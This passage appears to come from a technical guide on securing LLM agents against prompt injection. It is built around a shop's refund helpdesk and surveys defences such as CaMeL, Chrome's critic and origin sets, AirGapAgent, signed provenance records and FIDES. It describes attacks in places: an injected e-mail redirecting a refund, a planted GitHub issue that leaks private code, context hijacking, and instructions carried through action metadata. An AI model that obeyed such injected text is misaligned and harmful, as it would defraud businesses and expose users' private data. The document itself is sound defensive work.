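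A model that plans before it reads a document can't adjust the plan to what the document says. Peters-Gill and colleagues traced most of CaMeL's failed tasks to this limitation. In some of those tasks, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones. The plan had no step to check for this, so later steps used the wrong data.

A plan can include branches for different findings, but the number of branches grows quickly. Foerster and colleagues' plans for computer tasks averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. If a customer writes, "Please follow the returns procedure in the attached letter", no plan can safely comply, because the customer is asking the shop to take instructions from an untrusted document.

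### Which pattern suits which task

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that untrusted input must not be able to trigger any harmful action once an agent has read it. They describe six patterns that apply this principle and match them to ten example applications.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | Example applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Cause a wrong choice from the list | Customer service, file assistant |
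| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the text of an e-mail | Database queries, e-mail and calendar, file assistant |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value, and a later step combines the values | Misrepresent the attacker's own document, but no others | Product recommendations, CV screening, file assistant |
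| Dual model | A privileged model handles variables that a quarantined model fills | Supply false values | E-mail and calendar, bookings, CV screening, software engineering, file assistant |
| Code, then execute | The privileged model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Supply false values that no policy catches | E-mail and calendar, bookings |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's words once the model has turned them into a query | Influence the query | Customer service, medication leaflets, medical diagnosis |

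The customer service example, a furniture shop chatbot that can answer questions, file returns and cancel orders, is similar to the helpdesk. For the action selector, the researchers suggest comparing each message with a list of approved requests and carrying out the closest match, if it is close enough. They accept that this will sometimes block a legitimate but unanticipated request. For context minimisation, the model that writes the reply receives the approved request and its result, but not the customer's message.

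Their chatbot has an advantage over the helpdesk because a customer can log in, which lets software restrict the session to that customer's orders. The shop could get the same protection by answering refund requests with a link to a page where the customer logs in and confirms the order. Sending that link is a safe action to put on the list, as long as software writes the link.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns, since no single one is likely to be enough. For the helpdesk, an action selector that receives typed values is a good combination. A quarantined model fills in the type of request, the order number, the amount and the yes-or-no answer about the account. Software then checks these values and runs a fixed procedure for that type of request.

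### The cost in usefulness

Critics argue that these designs are secure mainly because they do so little. Willison called his own 2023 proposal "pretty bad", saying it makes assistants harder to build and worse to use.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that the usual tests understate how much utility is lost to such defences. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after reading something, so a defence that never deviates from its first plan can still score well. Their own 60 tasks all require replanning and contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a request to log in before paying. CaMeL had "severe utility drops" on these tasks.

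The loss can be large even without such tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured utility on industrial maintenance tasks, where CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Separating the two channels lowered it by another 3.2 points.

The loss may shrink as models improve. For the two strongest models in that test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, CaMeL lowered scores by 13.4 points, and the separate channels lowered them by less than one additional point. Better planning also helps. When Foerster and colleagues told the privileged model to check the state of the screen before each action and to write a branch for each likely surprise, the share of tasks completed within three attempts rose from 18.3% to 58.3%.

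The headline result is that the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models, but this counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With a single attempt, the figure was 28.4%. The single-attempt figure is more relevant to actions such as paying a refund, which a shop can't repeat five times to keep the best result.

The helpdesk doesn't need a general-purpose agent. Most of the lost usefulness comes from tasks that nobody could plan in advance, whereas a helpdesk does the same few jobs every day. A programmer can write the refund procedure once, so no model has to write a plan. Understanding the e-mail still requires a language model, and the quarantined model does that. Messages that don't fit the fields go to staff, so those customers wait longer but still get an answer.

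Before it builds anything, the shop can estimate how limiting this restriction would be by counting how many of a few hundred old e-mails fit the four fields. If most do, the restriction does little harm. If half need a person to handle them, the shop should add more fixed choices for the common exceptions rather than a field for free text.

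## Deciding which component may read the original input

Some component has to read the customer's e-mail before the shop can act on it. The quarantined model reads it, but the builder still has to decide whether the router, the core model, the payment software and the staff may read it too. A useful rule is least privilege, the computer security principle that each part of a system should get only the access its job requires. Here, a component should receive the original input only if its job depends on the exact words. Any component that reads it should have as little power to act as possible.

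The rule excludes more components than one might expect, including the router, which needs only the request's type (one of four). The limit on power matters most for models, because instructions in the input can change their task. Ordinary software that searches an e-mail for a six-digit number may have bugs, but text in the e-mail can't give it a different task.

### Five arrangements for the core model

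A builder can give the core model more or less contact with the original.

| Arrangement | Security cost | Errors it catches | Privacy effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Only what the guard's output can carry | None | The core model's provider never receives the e-mail |
| Narrow questions to a quarantined model that can read the original | A few bits per answer, which the attacker may control | Omissions that the core model thinks to ask about | The provider receives only the answers |
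| Exact passages fetched by software | The attacker's own sentences reach the core model | Altered amounts, lost negations, invented approvals | The provider receives the quoted sentences and any personal details in them |
| Full access with tools switched off | An injection can control everything the model writes | Most errors that a careful reader would notice | The provider receives the whole e-mail |
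| Referral to a person | Staff can be deceived, and they tire | Odd requests, and false claims that a phone call can settle | An employee reads the e-mail, but no other company has to |

Narrow questions let the core model follow up on what it finds. If the order record shows that the kettle is still in stock, the core model can ask whether the customer would accept a replacement, with "yes", "no" and "not stated" as the only answers. *SPIDES* (2026), a design for browser agents, assumes that once a model has read untrusted content, an attacker chooses every answer it gives. A builder can apply that assumption by working out what harm the worst possible answer to each question would do. In this case, the shop would send a kettle that the customer doesn't want. The software should also limit the number of questions, because fifty yes-or-no answers are more than enough to encode a set of bank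 details.

When the core model needs exact passages from the original input, software numbers the sentences and copies out the ones the model requests. No other model can alter the wording, but the text is still untrusted, and a sentence can mislead if a condition stated nearby is left out. Copying the neighbouring sentences too reduces the risk of missing a condition but exposes the core model to more untrusted text.

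If a model has full access to the original input, its tools have to stay off for as long as that text remains in its context. If the shop's software lets the core model read the e-mail and then turns on the refund tool later in the same conversation, the model can issue refunds while the stranger's text is still in its context. Any model with tools should work in a new conversation that contains only checked values. A model without tools can still do damage through its replies, as the dealership's bot did when it agreed to sell a Tahoe for $1, so staff should read its drafts before they go out.

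Referral helps only if the person sees the real action. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) points out that someone who approves an agent's action sees only the confirmation dialog. If the core model writes that dialog, an injection can make a payment to a new account look routine. The paper's card builds the dialog from the action itself, ties the approval to that exact action, and checks the action again just before execution in case the web page has changed. In the helpdesk, the payment software should therefore fill in the order, amount and account on the approval screen and show the original e-mail beside them.

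Referrals should also be rare. OpenAI warns about asking people to confirm too much, and research cited in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) supports that warning.

### Checking a refund without trusting either model

The controller can compare the three most important values in a refund with the original e-mail and the order database, so the shop doesn't have to rely on either model for them.

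1. **Order number.** The quarantined model returns a six-digit number. The controller removes spaces and hyphens from a copy of the e-mail, searches for that number and looks it up in the database. If the number isn't in the e-mail, the model misread or invented it. If the e-mail contains several valid order numbers, or the sender's address doesn't match the order, the case goes to a person.
2. **Amount.** The controller takes the price from the order record and subtracts any refund that the shop has already paid. The result is the most that the customer can receive. If the e-mail names an amount, the controller compares it with the model's figure, which would catch a summary that turned £19.00 into £190.
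3. **Account.** The payment software uses the account in the shop's own payment record, and never one from the e-mail or from a model. The controller also searches the e-mail for anything that looks like bank details and sends the case to a person if they differ from the record.

The e-mail about the £190 would fail the third check, and a member of staff would see it. An attacker could avoid the search by writing the digits as words, but the money would then go to the account that paid for the order, because nothing in the e-mail can supply a different one.

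These checks don't establish that the customer deserves a refund, or even wants one. If the quarantined model overlooks a "not", the order number, amount and account can all be correct even though the customer didn't want a refund. Someone who knows an order number and fakes the sender's address could also trigger a refund the customer never asked for. Requiring the customer to confirm the refund through their account on the shop's website would prevent both.

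### Chrome's planner, critic and origin sets

Google had to make a similar decision for auto browse, the Chrome agent that clicks and types on websites for the user. The agent's main model has to read a page to know where to click. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025), by Nathan Parker of Chrome's security team, describes a design that lets this model read web pages but limits the effects of its decisions.

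If a user asks the agent to buy a T-shirt, the process is roughly as follows:

1. A gating function decides which origins are relevant to the task. An origin is, roughly, one website.
2. The planner, a Gemini model, reads pages from those origins and proposes an action, such as adding a shirt to the cart. Google trains it on known attacks and uses prompting techniques that favour the user's instructions over the page's.
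3. The User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini model, decides whether the action serves the user's goal. It sees only metadata about the action, not the page.
4. If the critic approves, the browser carries out the action. If not, the critic gives the planner feedback, and the planner tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.
5. Before a purchase, the agent tries to pause and asks the user to approve it or to complete it personally.

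The dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired Chrome's critic. In those designs, the model that chooses actions never reads untrusted text, but Chrome's planner does, and the isolated critic can only veto the actions it proposes. An injection that takes over the planner can therefore make it propose any action, and the attack succeeds if the critic and the other checks allow that action.

The origin sets limit the damage in that case. Each session has a read-only set, whose pages the agent may read, and a read-writable set, where it may also click and type. Data from either set can flow only to read-writable origins. Chrome hides an iframe (a page embedded in another page) from the agent if its origin is in neither set, so an advertiser's text might never reach the planner.

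The planner can't add an origin by itself. A variant of the critic checks each new one, and neither this variant nor the gating function sees untrusted web content. Ordinary code also limits model-written web addresses to known public ones. Without that rule, a compromised agent could leak a passport number by requesting a page whose address contains the number.

Chrome applies further checks whatever the planner proposes. It asks the user before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and before the agent signs in with a saved password, which the model can't read. A classifier also scans every page for injections while the planner works.

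Origin sets extend the same-origin policy, the browser rule that stops one website from reading or changing another's pages. Trail of Bits also recommends extending that policy to agents. But trusting content by origin is crude, because one page can have many authors. *SPIDES* gives the example of a shopping site that shows its own text beside customer reviews. A review can trigger a purchase if the agent trusts the whole origin, but the user has to approve every consequential action if the agent trusts none of it.

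*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) instead proposes having site owners label the regions they can't vouch for and hiding those regions from the agent. This depends on owners being honest and willing to label them. The problem is easier for the helpdesk, because the shop owns its order database and can mark the delivery notes as untrusted itself.

### Whether metadata can carry an attacker's text

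Parker writes that the critic "cannot be poisoned directly from the web". It could still be poisoned indirectly, because the planner that proposes the action has read the page. Parker doesn't list the metadata fields, so the table shows how much risk some plausible ones would carry.

| Field | Who can influence it | Can it carry an instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of action, such as click or type | The planner, from a fixed list | No |
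| Website's domain name | Whoever registered the domain | A short one |
| Full web address | The site's owner, or the planner | Yes, unless software restricts it |
| Label on a button | The page's author | Yes |
| Text to type into a form | The planner, after reading the page | Yes |
| Planner's reason for the action | The planner, after reading the page | Yes |

*SPIDES* assumes that once the planner reads a hostile page, an attacker chooses everything the planner writes. The attacker could then use the last two fields to address the critic in free prose. Any critic that receives those fields is only as well protected as a core model behind a rewriting guard.

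Tool descriptions are another possible route for prompt injection. WebMCP is a proposed standard that lets a website offer functions an agent can call instead of clicking through pages. Montti (2026) reports in *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns* that Chrome's guidance cautions that the tools an agent trusts can be used to manipulate it. The website supplies each tool's name and description, even though they may look like harmless metadata.

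A builder can make a critic safer by giving it only fixed choices, numbers and variable names, but the critic then has less information about the action. If its input shows only that the agent is trying to type something into a form, it can't distinguish a T-shirt size from a passport number. Software that tracks where data came from can supply part of the missing information as a yes-or-no value, such as whether the text includes data from another website.

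A critic still can't detect a false premise from clean metadata. *Standing, Not Truth* (2026) makes this argument about defences that test whether an action serves the user's goal. An agent that reads a page with a false claim about one software package may install a competing package. The installation serves the user's goal and the page contained no instruction, so the action passes the test. In the helpdesk, a critic might likewise approve a refund to a new account because a refund resolves the complaint.

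### What Google shipped and what changed in 2026

Unlike the full design, the first version of Chrome's origin gating tracked only the read-writable set. This limited where the agent could act but did not separately limit what it could read. Google launched auto browse on 28 January 2026 as a preview for paying subscribers in the United States, according to Android Authority's *Chrome's latest feature lets you put your web browsing on autopilot* (2026).

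Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers at about that time. Chrome's agent read iframes from other websites when they asked it about a page. This fits the missing read-only set, although their tests weren't designed to find the cause. The agent refused to follow instructions on a test page, but the injection was deliberately simple. They completed a data-theft attack only on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. Chrome had the other preconditions for the same attack, so its safety depended on how well it resisted injections. They also found it unclear how Chrome decides that an origin is relevant, or how well that decision withstands malicious input.

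In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that existing agentic browsers frequently broke the same-origin policy during ordinary use as well as under attack. They built an enforcement mechanism into the open-source browser BrowserOS and report that it preserved the agent's usefulness and slowed it only slightly.

*Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reports that by April, Google was adjusting its protections to real-world use and had built more sets of test attacks. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), from August, describes the same basic design. The critic still receives only metadata, Chrome still limits the agent to relevant origins, and a person still has to approve financial transactions. For business customers, Google had added rules against data leaks and applied each employee's access limits to that employee's agent.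 Berschadski doesn't mention a separate read-only set, so it is unclear whether Chrome now enforces one.

The design has not made Chrome immune. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that the security company Zenity Labs demonstrated vulnerabilities in five AI browsers, including Gemini in Chrome, at the Black Hat conference. Because the five products have different designs, the general finding doesn't show which of Chrome's layers failed. Parker says that Google measures attack success rates in automated tests but gives no figures, so the case for the critic rests mostly on its design.

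### Choosing which private data the working model receives

Chrome's critic model never reads the web page. Isolating a model in this way can also protect private data if that model controls what the working model receives.

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) studies a personal assistant that deals with outsiders, such as a restaurant taking a booking. The restaurant may need the user's phone number but has no reason to ask about their medication. In an attack the researchers call context hijacking, the outsider invents a situation in which sharing seems justified. One example is an alien invasion that the user can stop only by revealing personal details.

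AirGapAgent splits the assistant into two models:

1. The user states the task before any contact with the outsider.
2. The minimiser, a model that sees only the task and the user's data, selects the fields that suit the task.
3. A second model talks to the outsider and receives only those fields.

If *t* is the task, *U* the user's data and *q* the outsider's question, then

selected data = M(*t*, *U*)

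answer = A(*q*, *t*, selected data)

where M is the minimiser and A is the model that answers. The question *q* doesn't appear in the first line, so it can't affect the selection. An attacker who fools the second model can get at most the selected fields.

The AirGapAgent paper tests the design on invented user profiles with 26 fields each. With Gemini Ultra as an ordinary agent, the share of private data that stayed protected fell from 94% to 45% after a single hijacking question. With AirGapAgent, the share was 97%. The model is old, each conversation had only one question and one answer, and real personal data rarely comes in neat fields. The separation should still help with newer models because it doesn't depend on the second model resisting the attack, but it does depend on how well the minimiser chooses what to pass on. If the minimiser leaves out something that the outsider legitimately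 needs, the assistant has to ask the user for permission to share it.

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) argues that simply sharing or withholding each item is too coarse. A travel agent needs to know roughly where a trip starts, but not the user's home address. The paper's Data Abstraction Firewall replaces the address with "departing from the Paris area" and an exact age with "adult". The firewall is a model that receives the raw data and rules for the type of task. It doesn't see the outside agent's messages. It also doesn't see the assistant's query, because those messages may have influenced its wording.

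In the second component, the Language Converter Firewall, a model turns each incoming message into fields such as room type and price. Ordinary software then removes any field or value that the specification doesn't allow and replaces names with labels such as "hotel_3". If a hotel's name is an instruction, the assistant therefore receives only the label. When the assistant replies, software puts the real name back.

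A model wrote the rules for both firewalls from example conversations. The researchers gave it only harmless conversations for the list of permitted fields, so that an attacker's requests couldn't add a field for, say, a full medical history. They also included attacks in the examples for the privacy rules, because harmless conversations alone might have made those rules too permissive.

The table shows attack success rates with GPT-5 on travel planning. Privacy attacks tried to extract personal data, while security attacks tried to change the assistant's choices or actions.

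| Firewalls in use | Privacy attacks | Security attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% |
| Data abstraction only | 29.3% | 30.8% |
| Language conversion only | 20.7% | 1.1% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% |

The difference between 1.1% and 3.3% is within the margin of error. Across travel, property and insurance tasks, the two firewalls together reduced privacy attacks on GPT-5 from 84.7% to 10.2% and security attacks from 60.4% to 3.4%. The quality of the assistant's plans mostly held steady or improved.

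The software check is a type check, so false values pass it. The converter could turn a price of €145 into €154, or the outside agent could lie about its cancellation policy. Abdelnabi and colleagues' claim that the check catches any error or manipulation that survives the conversion is therefore too strong.

The helpdesk can use the same separation without a second model, since an order record already has fixed fields. A programmer can list the fields that each type of request needs. For a refund, these are the item, the price, the delivery date and any earlier refund. AirGapAgent relies on a trusted user to state the task, but the helpdesk gets the type of request from the stranger's e-mail. An attacker can therefore choose which of the four lists applies, so none of them should include a customer's address or anyone else's order.

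### Permissions for the helpdesk

With these rules, the core model that proposes refunds doesn't read the e-mail. A separate drafting model reads it and helps staff when the exact words matter, as in a legal complaint. The drafting model has no tools and no access to order records. The controller can read both the e-mail and private data, but it is ordinary software and can't send anything outside the shop. Only a member of staff has all four kinds of access.

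| Component | Original input | Private data beyond the e-mail | Tools | Outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming mail software | Yes, to store it | None | None | Receives e-mail only |
| Quarantined model | Yes | None | None | None |
| Controller | Yes, to search for numbers | Order and payment records | Look up orders, pass on checked values | None |
| Router | No, only the type of request | None | Choose a destination from a fixed list | None |
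| Core model | No, only checked values and answers to narrow questions | Item, price, delivery date and earlier refunds for one order | Propose a refund or replacement, choose a standard reply | None |
| Drafting model | Yes | None | None | None, since staff read its drafts |
| Payment software | No | Payment record for the order | Pay up to £200, within the order's price, to the account that paid | Bank |
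| Outgoing mail software | No | E-mail address on the order | Send standard replies and drafts that staff have approved | Customer |
| Member of staff | Yes, beside the proposed action | Full order record | Approve exceptions, including other accounts | Customer, and the bank through the payment software |

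## Recording where each piece of text came from

The permissions in the table limit the harm any component can do, but the shop may still pay a wrong refund. Staff then need to find out whether the customer asked for it, the quarantined model misread the e-mail, or the controller has a bug. They can trace the mistake with a provenance record, which shows where a piece of text came from and what each component did to it. The record also includes the trust label, so the payment software can check the label before sending any money.

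### What the record contains

Software should write a record whenever text passes from one component to another. The table shows an example record for the e-mail about the £190, using the rewriting guard that the shop started with. In this example, the injection worked on the guard, which wrote that the customer is approved for a £190 refund to the new account.

| Field | Purpose | Entry for the guard's summary |
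|---|---|---|
| Record number and inputs | Links the text to everything that influenced it | Record 2; inputs are record 1 (the e-mail as it arrived) and the guard's system prompt |
| Source | States who could have written the text | E-mail from an unverified address |
| Trust label | Tells later components how far to trust the text | 0 |
| Checks passed | Explains any rise in the label | None |
| Hash of the original | Ties the record to the exact e-mail | 64 characters starting 7c1e |
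| Hash of the output | Ties the record to the exact summary | 64 characters starting b80d |
| Component and version | Lets staff repeat the step | Guard model, version 3; system prompt, version 14 |
| Kind of change | Comes from a fixed list: none, deletion, extraction, rewriting | Rewriting |
| Passages removed or added | Shows where to look for mistakes | No sentence kept word for word; new word "approved"; no new numbers |
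| Time | Puts the steps in order | 3 December 2026, 10:42:07 UTC |
| Signature | Shows which software wrote the record | Controller's signature |

From the entry on passages, a reviewer can see that the guard invented the approval and that the account number came from the e-mail. The next record, for the tool call, would list record 2 and the order record as its inputs, so the reviewer could trace the account number to the e-mail in two steps. The version numbers matter because a provider may update the guard model, or staff may edit its prompt, before anyone investigates.

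In the redesigned helpdesk, the record would label the kind of change as "extraction". It would also list each value the quarantined model returned and the number of the sentence where the controller found it.

### Why software outside the models has to write it

A record that the guard writes about itself is unreliable, because an injection that makes the guard approve a refund can also make it report a trust label of 2 and no added words. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an open-source research assistant that takes the record "out of the agent's hands entirely". Software logs every tool call as one line in an append-only file. *PCM* (2026) describes a protocol for messages between agents, in which a signing program fills in the sender and time itself and never lets an agent read its keys or write to its log.

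*Toward Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Abdel Moaty and Almutairi, 2025) proposes a provenance ledger that is weaker in this respect. The ledger stores a trust score for each piece of text, but a model sets that score based on whether the text looks like an injection. An injection that the model fails to detect would therefore enter the ledger with a high score.

The payment software has to refuse any refund that arrives without a valid record, and any refund that depends on a value with label 0 that no check has endorsed, because the record doesn't stop a payment by itself. If the recording software fails, the case should go to a person.

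### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. The hash function SHA-256 turns a text of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing £19 to £190 in the text gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so if the stored e-mail still matches the hash in its record, it is the e-mail that the software hashed.

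A hash doesn't show who wrote the text or whether the text is true. Someone who can edit both the e-mail and the record can also calculate a new hash. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests chaining the records so that each includes the hash of the one before it. Anyone who alters an old record then has to recalculate the hashes in all the later records. The shop can detect even that if it regularly copies the latest hash to a system that the log's administrators can't edit.

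A digital signature shows who vouched for a text. The signer keeps a private key secret and gives the matching public key to anyone who needs to check its signatures. Software combines the private key with the record to produce the signature. If the signature passes the check, someone with the private key signed exactly that record. HMAC, which takes less computation, uses one secret key both to create and to check an authentication code. It also detects changes, but any component that can check a code can create one too, so the code doesn't show which component created it.

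The software must write every signed record in one fixed format, because an ambiguous format might let one signature fit two different records. Each record also needs a case number and a random number that the software never reuses. Otherwise an attacker could resend a copy of an old signed approval.

A signature shows only who sent a message and that nobody altered it afterwards. The sender may still have been wrong, or an attacker may have manipulated the sender. *PCM* lists other things its signed messages don't prove, including that the information is still current and that the sender disclosed every relevant record. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) likewise warns that signing doesn't protect against messages from compromised agents.

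### A study in which signing seemed to stop manipulation

One well-publicised set of figures appears to contradict that warning. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested a system of six agents that analysed financial documents. An orchestrator gave work to agents for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. The researchers tried 14 types of attack with 50 payloads each, and counted an attack as successful if an agent did something outside its permitted role. They ran the attacks on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which are all old models now, and reported the highest success rate among the three.

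They then added four defences:

- Software signed every message between agents and attached a record of its origin and earlier contributors. Agents quarantined unsigned messages.
- A sanitiser at each agent's boundary checked the format and length of messages and looked for instructions.
- Each agent could use only the tools that its role required.
- A monitor looked for unusual patterns of communication.

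| Attack category | Types | Prompts only | With signing | With all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, through the user's input | 3 | 19% | 19% | 3.8% |
| Indirect, through tool outputs | 4 | 43% | 43% | 4.6% |
| Between agents, through messages | 4 | 31% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| Cascading, through the orchestrator | 3 | 28% | 18% | 3.4% |

The fall from 31% to 2.8% is hard to explain. Paul and Nandy say it happened because injected instructions can't forge a valid signature. Signatures would stop an outsider who slips messages into the channel, but the attackers in this study could control only the content that agents read, such as documents and database records. In response poisoning, a manipulated agent puts the harmful instruction in its own output. The system would sign that output like any other, and the next agent would accept it.

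The arithmetic raises the same doubt. Response poisoning succeeded 36% of the time without the defences. Context window pollution, in which long messages push the receiver's own instructions out of its context, succeeded 28% of the time. Signing has no obvious effect on either, and the paper doesn't list the second among the attacks that signing prevents. Even if signing stopped the category's other two attack types completely, the average would be

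(36% + 28% + 0% + 0%) / 4 = 16%

If signing also stopped response poisoning, the remaining attack would still give an average of 7%.

The researchers may have inserted the hostile messages directly, without valid signatures. In that case, the test measured protection against forgery, which signing does provide. Alternatively, receivers may have used the list of earlier contributors to reject messages, but the paper describes no such rule. The paper also doesn't report results for each attack type with signing on, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

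The overall result has a problem too. Paul and Nandy report that all four defences together cut the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. Weighting the four categories by their number of attack types gives 31.2% for the baseline, which matches. For the combined defences, the same calculation gives

(3 × 3.8% + 4 × 4.6% + 4 × 1.2% + 3 × 3.4%) / 14 = 3.2%

The true figure may be better than the stated one, but the mismatch is another reason not to base a pipeline's design on these numbers.

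Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, tested tampering and manipulation separately. In their system, an orchestrator lists a request's requirements, each with an exact quotation and a rule that software can check. Software signs the list, other models propose a decision, and the software compares the decision with the list before acting. The table shows how often the system acted on a decision that broke one of the user's requirements.

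| Model | Attacker changes the list in transit: unsigned → signed | Signed list: no attack → injection before signing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 79.2% → 0% | 14.6% → 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% → 0% | 11.1% → 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 91.7% → 0% | 16.7% → 97.2% |

Signing caught every change made to the list in transit, because the altered list no longer matched its signature and the system refused to act on it. But a single hostile line in the request defeated this protection, because the orchestrator read the request before the software signed anything. Every unsafe decision under that attack came from a list that was already wrong when the software signed it. These models are small, and stronger ones may resist a hostile line better, but the signature would still not show whether they had.

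Chen and colleagues also tried checking the list before signing, for example by looking for words such as "must" in parts of the request that the list didn't cover. The checks blocked all the unsafe decisions from these injections, but they also rejected 45.8%, 11.1% and 22.2% of ordinary requests with the three models. The researchers had based the checks partly on the wording of their own attacks, so other attacks would probably succeed more often.

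In the helpdesk, the controller's signature on record 2 therefore shows that the controller recorded this summary and that nobody has changed the record since. The signature is valid even though the approval in the summary was invented.

The list of inputs is more useful against manipulation. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) studied agents that save notes and read them in later sessions. Such an agent may summarise a hostile web page and sign the summary as its own work. In scripted tests, signatures alone stopped one of three kinds of attack on the agent's memory. Adding a record of what each note was based on stopped all three, because software could block a sensitive action if the note behind it could be traced to an outside source.

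### Information-flow control and FIDES

Information-flow control applies this idea to every piece of data in a system. Software attaches labels to the data, passes them on to whatever the data influences, and checks them before each action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft.

A FIDES label has two parts. The integrity part is "trusted" or "untrusted" and follows the labelling rule that the helpdesk uses, so one untrusted input makes the result untrusted. The confidentiality part lists who may read the data. Only people who may read every input may read the result:

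readers(output) = readers(input 1) ∩ readers(input 2)

For example, the shop and Alice may read Alice's order record, and the shop and Ben may read Ben's. If a model's input includes both records, only the shop may read the output, so the software won't send it to either customer.

Two policies use these labels. The first allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it. The second allows a tool to send data out only if every recipient may read it. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* explains how the labels would have prevented the 2025 attack in which a planted GitHub issue made an assistant publish private code:

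1. The assistant reads the public issue. Software labels the issue untrusted, and the conversation becomes untrusted too.
2. The model obeys the planted instruction and reads the private code. The software allows this, but the conversation is now both untrusted and private.
3. The model asks to post the code in public.
4. The software compares the conversation's label with the policy for posting. It blocks the call or asks a person to decide.

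In this example, the model can be completely deceived without causing a leak. CaMeL's capabilities give similar protection, but FIDES doesn't have to set its plan in advance. If a tool returns data that would lower the conversation's label, FIDES hides the data behind a variable name, as in the dual-model pattern. The main model can still open the variable, but doing so lowers the label.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The table shows the tradeoff in usefulness, measured as the percentage of ordinary tasks completed with no attack.

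| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With checks on, FIDES completed, on average, 8 percentage points more of the tasks than the ordinary agent. The lead grew to 16 points with o1, a reasoning model that used the variables more skilfully. Both models are old, and current ones would probably lose less.

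The zero was measured with labels that were right by design, because the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A real shop would have to work out for itself which fields are untrusted, such as delivery notes written by customers. The researchers also excluded attacks that changed only the text of an answer without breaking a policy. FIDES doesn't track what an outsider can infer from the agent's choice of actions, which Garby and colleagues criticise.

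In May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that FIDES treats data from any unlabeled tool as trusted and public, so a builder who forgets one label leaves a gap without any warning. The helpdesk should do the opposite and give label 0 to anything without a record.

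### When nearly everything is untrusted

The ordinary agent's banking score fell from 98.8% to 37.5% even with no attacks. Many of the banking tasks involve reading a file, and once the agent had read one, the policy blocked its payments for the rest of the task. This is the main difficulty with information-flow control. A model's output depends on its whole input in ways nobody can fully trace, so the software has to give the whole output the lowest label in that input. If the output goes into a file or another model's input, the label spreads further. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) calls this problem "label creep".

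*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a recent Microsoft system, uses labels with an agent that types commands into a computer. It tracks which files each command opens and which websites it contacts, and combines their labels. It stores the result with every file the command changes, so the label is still there when the agent opens the file weeks later.

The researchers ran the agent on GPT-6.2 Sol and assumed that once hostile text reached the model, the attacker controlled everything the model wrote. None of the 40 attacks succeeded. When no person was available to approve blocked actions, the agent completed all 18 runs of office tasks that used only trusted data, but only 12 of the 33 that involved untrusted data.

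The failures were concentrated in runs that combined untrusted data with private data. The agent completed only 6 of those 27 runs, but all 6 that combined untrusted data with public data. The helpdesk also combines untrusted and private data, since it reads e-mails from strangers and looks up customers' orders. When a person could approve exceptions, the agent completed 21 of the 27 runs with private data.

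Builders have three main ways to limit the spread of low labels.

**Separate calls.** If a model reads each source in a new conversation, a hostile text can lower the trust label of only that call's output. The helpdesk should therefore never process two customers' e-mails in one conversation. Summarising ten e-mails in one call would save a little money, but one attacker could then influence the summaries of the other nine. Separate calls don't help when a decision depends on untrusted text, as in about 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and in the shop's refund decision, which depends on the customer's e-mail.

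**Links between passages.** Software can try to record which parts of the input influenced each part of the output, and combine only those input parts' labels. This influence is hard to determine. Even if a model cites paragraph 3 as the basis for a sentence, paragraph 5 may also have influenced it. Costa and colleagues mention a stricter method, in which software selects the messages that mattered and has the model write its answer again from those alone. The other messages can't affect the second answer directly, but they may have affected which messages the software selected.

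*MemLineage* gives each link a weight for the estimated strength of the influence and ignores links below a threshold. In one of its tests, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 70% of the weight before it. The fifth link then has a weight of

0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22

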